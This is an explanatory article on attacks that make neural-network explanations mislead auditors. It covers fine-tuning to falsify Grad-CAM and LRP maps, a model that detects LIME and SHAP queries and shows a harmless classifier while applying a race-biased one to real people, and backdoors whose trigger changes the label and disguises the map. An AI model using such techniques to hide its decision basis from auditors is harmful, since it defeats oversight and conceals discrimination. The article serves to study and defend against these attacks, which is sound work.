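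Active fooling was less reliable. On 200 test pictures that combined elephants and fire engines, a penalty on LRP swapped the two objects' LRP maps in about 95% of cases for VGG19, about a third for ResNet-50 and none for DenseNet-121. With the penalty on Grad-CAM, VGG19's elephant map changed as intended in 1% of cases and its fire-engine map in 70%.

The fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. The original networks classified 72.4% to 76.1% of the images correctly, so a loss of this size would not look suspicious to someone who saw only the altered network.

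### Whether the network's reasons changed too

Retraining might have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new map could be correct. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet-121 with top-k fooling. They altered parts of each image step by step, starting with those a map ranked highest, and measured how much the prediction worsened. When they followed the original network's Grad-CAM map, the predictions of the original and retrained networks worsened almost equally. When they followed the retrained network's map, its predictions worsened less than with a random order. The retrained network therefore still relied on much the same parts of the image, but its map ranked those parts low. This is good evidence that the map was wrong, though it covers only one network and one type of fooling.

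A network with three input pixels shows how a map can change so much while the output stays the same. Suppose the score for a class is simply $x_3$, the brightness of a pixel on the object. Pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie side by side in the border and have the same brightness in every real photograph. The supplier changes the score to

$$s = x_3 + 5\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

The added term is zero for every real photograph, so no prediction changes. But the gradient changes from (0, 0, 1) to (5, −5, 1), and a map of gradient sizes assigns 10/11 of its total to the border. An occlusion map would reveal the manipulation, because covering both border pixels with the same grey would leave the score unchanged. Heo and colleagues describe the same possibility geometrically, noting that two decision boundaries can classify the data almost equally well and still have very different gradients.

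Their other checks suggest that the alteration is hard to detect. Small random changes to the weights affected the accuracy of the original and altered networks similarly and did not undo the fooling. Location fooling also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. SmoothGrad's averaged maps were harder to falsify. VGG19 lost about 10% of its top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the right label among the network's first five guesses) before the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong. Averaging would not help with the three-pixel network, because its gradient is the same at every input and SmoothGrad would show the same misleading map.

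### Subtracting the other classes

The 2025 paper *DiffGradCAM* describes a form of passive fooling in which the misleading map is designed to look more normal. The target map, called a "salience-hoax activation map", places heat around the edge of the image and spreads it about as widely as the maps of some networks trained on human annotations. On a 7 × 7 grid, 28 cells are 1 and the rest are 0. The target map's entropy, a measure of spread, is $\ln 28 \approx 3.33$, compared with an average of 3.35 for those networks' maps.

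The researchers trained DenseNet classifiers to sort images into seven categories, including real irises, printouts and patterned contact lenses. The loss combined classification error with the distance between the network's map and a target map. With targets based on human annotations, accuracy was 97.2%. With the hoax map as the target, accuracy was 97.7%, and Grad-CAM highlighted the border.

This result also casts doubt on training meant to make networks rely on the right parts of an image. The loss had the same form in both cases, and the networks trained to highlight the border classified irises just as well. In the survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2024), Noppel and Wressnegger ask whether such training stops a network from relying on misleading features or accidentally forges its explanations.

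The proposed remedy, DiffGradCAM, replaces the class score $y^c$ in Grad-CAM's formula with a contrast between class scores. In the version that worked best overall, this is the score minus the average of the other classes' scores:

$$\Delta^c = y^c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne c} y^j,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Suppose two classes have scores of 5 and 1, and a retrained network adds 10 points from the border to both. The scores become 15 and 11, but the gap is still 4, so the probabilities stay the same. Grad-CAM for the first class now has 10 points of border evidence to show. In the contrast, the border's contribution cancels out.

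Inflating a single class score changes the gaps between scores, contrary to the paper's argument. The method is immune only to changes that affect all the scores equally.

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned four ImageNet networks with the hoax and compared each network's maps for 5,000 images before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the average squared change, with maps scaled from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order derivatives to weight each position separately.

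| Map | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++ | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

The contrast reduces the change by 55% to 84% on three networks but does not help on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Grad-CAM++, which uses no contrast, resists about as well as DiffGradCAM on those three networks, and adding the contrast to it makes little difference. On unaltered networks, DiffGradCAM's maps were almost identical to Grad-CAM's, so switching to DiffGradCAM has little downside but does not fix Grad-CAM's ordinary errors.

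The abstract describes DiffGradCAM as "not susceptible to passive fooling", but the researchers did not test it against an attacker who targets it. No experiment placed the penalty on its own map. Such an attack should be easy to set up, because the map comes from gradients, as Grad-CAM's does. In the three-pixel example, the supplier could add a different multiple of $(x_1 - x_2)$ to each class score. Predictions on real photographs would stay the same, and subtracting the average would not remove the border from the map.

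### Models that recognise an audit

Explanation methods that use only a model's outputs can be fooled in a different way. LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on altered copies of an input, which Kernel SHAP weights according to a rule from game theory. These copies often don't resemble real data. For example, if a record codes race as 0 or 1, adding random noise may produce a value of 0.37.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this difference. They trained a detector to distinguish real records from altered copies and combined it with two classifiers:

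$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The altered model applies a biased classifier $f$, which decides by race or gender alone, to real people. For most queries from LIME and SHAP, it instead applies a harmless classifier $\psi$, which uses an unrelated feature. Their explanations therefore largely describe $\psi$, even though $\psi$ is rarely used on real people.

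The researchers tested the attack on COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, crime data for 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applications. The table shows how often the sensitive feature no longer ranked as most important after the attack, when $\psi$ used a single unrelated feature. The last column shows how often the version built against SHAP agreed with the biased classifier on new records.

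| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement with biased classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built against LIME gave the same predictions as the biased classifier $f$ on every record. Attacks on SHAP were harder to carry out without side effects. On the crime data, the detector must have misclassified at least a quarter of the real records as artificial, because the combined model can differ from $f$ only when it uses $\psi$. When $\psi$ used two unrelated features, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on the crime data. SHAP's importance values must add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction, which tends to spread them over several features.

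The attack's success depends on how accurately the detector recognises artificial inputs. LIME was very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, exceeded 0.8. SHAP started to become vulnerable at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid the bias completely. Models built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP. Occlusion maps also rely on artificial inputs, so a supplier could probably train an image classifier to recognise the grey square and respond differently.

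*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) develops further attacks on methods of this kind, while *SHLIME* (2025) looks for a way to foil the original attack. An auditor with real records would not need an explanation method in the extreme cases that Slack and colleagues built. Their biased COMPAS classifier labels every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, so comparing the two groups would reveal the bias.

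### Maps that change when a trigger appears

Heo's altered networks give misleading maps for every image, so an auditor who examines a few may become suspicious. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, avoided this by making the false map depend on a trigger. They fine-tuned a small ResNet on both ordinary images and images with the trigger, using the loss

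$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{CE} + \lambda\,\mathrm{dsim}\big(h(x),\, r_x\big).$$

Here $\mathcal L_{CE}$ is the classification loss, and dsim measures how far the map $h(x)$ is from a target $r_x$. The target is the original network's map for ordinary images and a map chosen by the attacker for images with the trigger. The trigger was a white square with a black border, 4 pixels wide, in a 32 × 32 image.

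The researchers tried three uses of the trigger. In the first, it changes only the map, for instance to show a square. In the second, which they call a red herring, it changes the label and makes the map draw attention to something irrelevant. In the third, a full disguise, it changes the label but keeps the map that the original network gave for the image without the trigger.

In the red-herring tests, the altered networks had an accuracy of 91% to 92% on ordinary images, compared with 91.9% for the original network, and the trigger produced the attacker's label on at least 99.4% of images. Input gradients were harder to control than Grad-CAM because they consist of scattered points and do not easily form large highlighted patches.

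The preprint *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) tests the full disguise against SentiNet, the detector that cuts out the highlighted region of a Grad-CAM map and pastes it onto other images. With an ordinary backdoor, SentiNet's measurements distinguished images with the trigger from those without it with at least 97% accuracy. With the disguise, the best accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The region that SentiNet cut out hardly overlapped with the trigger. Lin and colleagues had found maps that missed a backdoor trigger by accident, but here the training loss is designed to produce such maps.

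For an Android malware classifier, the researchers used a red herring. The full disguise would be useless there, since an app labelled harmless should not come with an explanation that lists malicious features. The trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which a malware author can add to an app without affecting how it works. The altered classifier labelled all malware with the trigger harmless, and on average 99.9% of the ten most important features in its explanations were ones the attackers had chosen. On apps without the trigger, its F1 score fell only from 0.679 to 0.672.

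A backdoor made for one explanation method generally did not fool the others. Noppel and colleagues suggest comparing several methods as a defence, but note that an attacker could include several in the loss. They leave testing this to future work.

### What attackers change and what they hide

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) classifies attacks by whether they change the data, the model or the explanation. Backdoors usually change both the data and the model. In an unusual example from the survey, Viering and colleagues altered a network's weights to falsify its Grad-CAM maps and added a trigger that restores the original maps.

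Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish attackers who change the input, the model or the whole system that produces predictions and explanations. They also distinguish attackers by whether they want to alter or preserve the prediction and the map. The table shows how this scheme applies to the attacks described so far.

| Attack | Attacker changes | Prediction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches and perturbations against optical flow | Input | Altered | Ignored |
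| Hidden patch | Input | Altered | Altered |
| Label-preserving perturbation | Input | Preserved | Altered |
| Passive and active fooling | Model | Preserved | Altered |
| Backdoor that changes only the map | Input and model | Preserved | Altered |
| Red-herring backdoor | Input and model | Altered | Altered |
| Fully disguised backdoor | Input and model | Altered | Preserved |
| Biased classifier hidden from LIME and SHAP | System | Preserved | Altered |

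They also classify attacks by how precisely the attacker specifies the false map. An untargeted attack, such as top-k fooling, only moves the map away from the original. A targeted attack aims for one fixed map. In a semi-targeted attack, the desired map depends on the input. Examples are active fooling, which swaps two existing maps, and the hidden patch, which suppresses heat in one area.

When an attacker changes the model, "preserved" can mean either that the altered model is about as accurate as the original or that it gives the same answer on nearly every input. The second condition is much stricter, since two classifiers that are each right on 75% of images can disagree on up to half of them. Heo and colleagues reported accuracy, so an auditor with the original network's answers might still notice a difference.

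An attacker who controls the whole system can easily meet even the stricter condition by taking predictions from the biased model and explanations from an unbiased substitute that gives similar answers. The predictions then match the biased model's exactly, but the explanations, though they may be faithful to the substitute, describe a model that did not make the decision.
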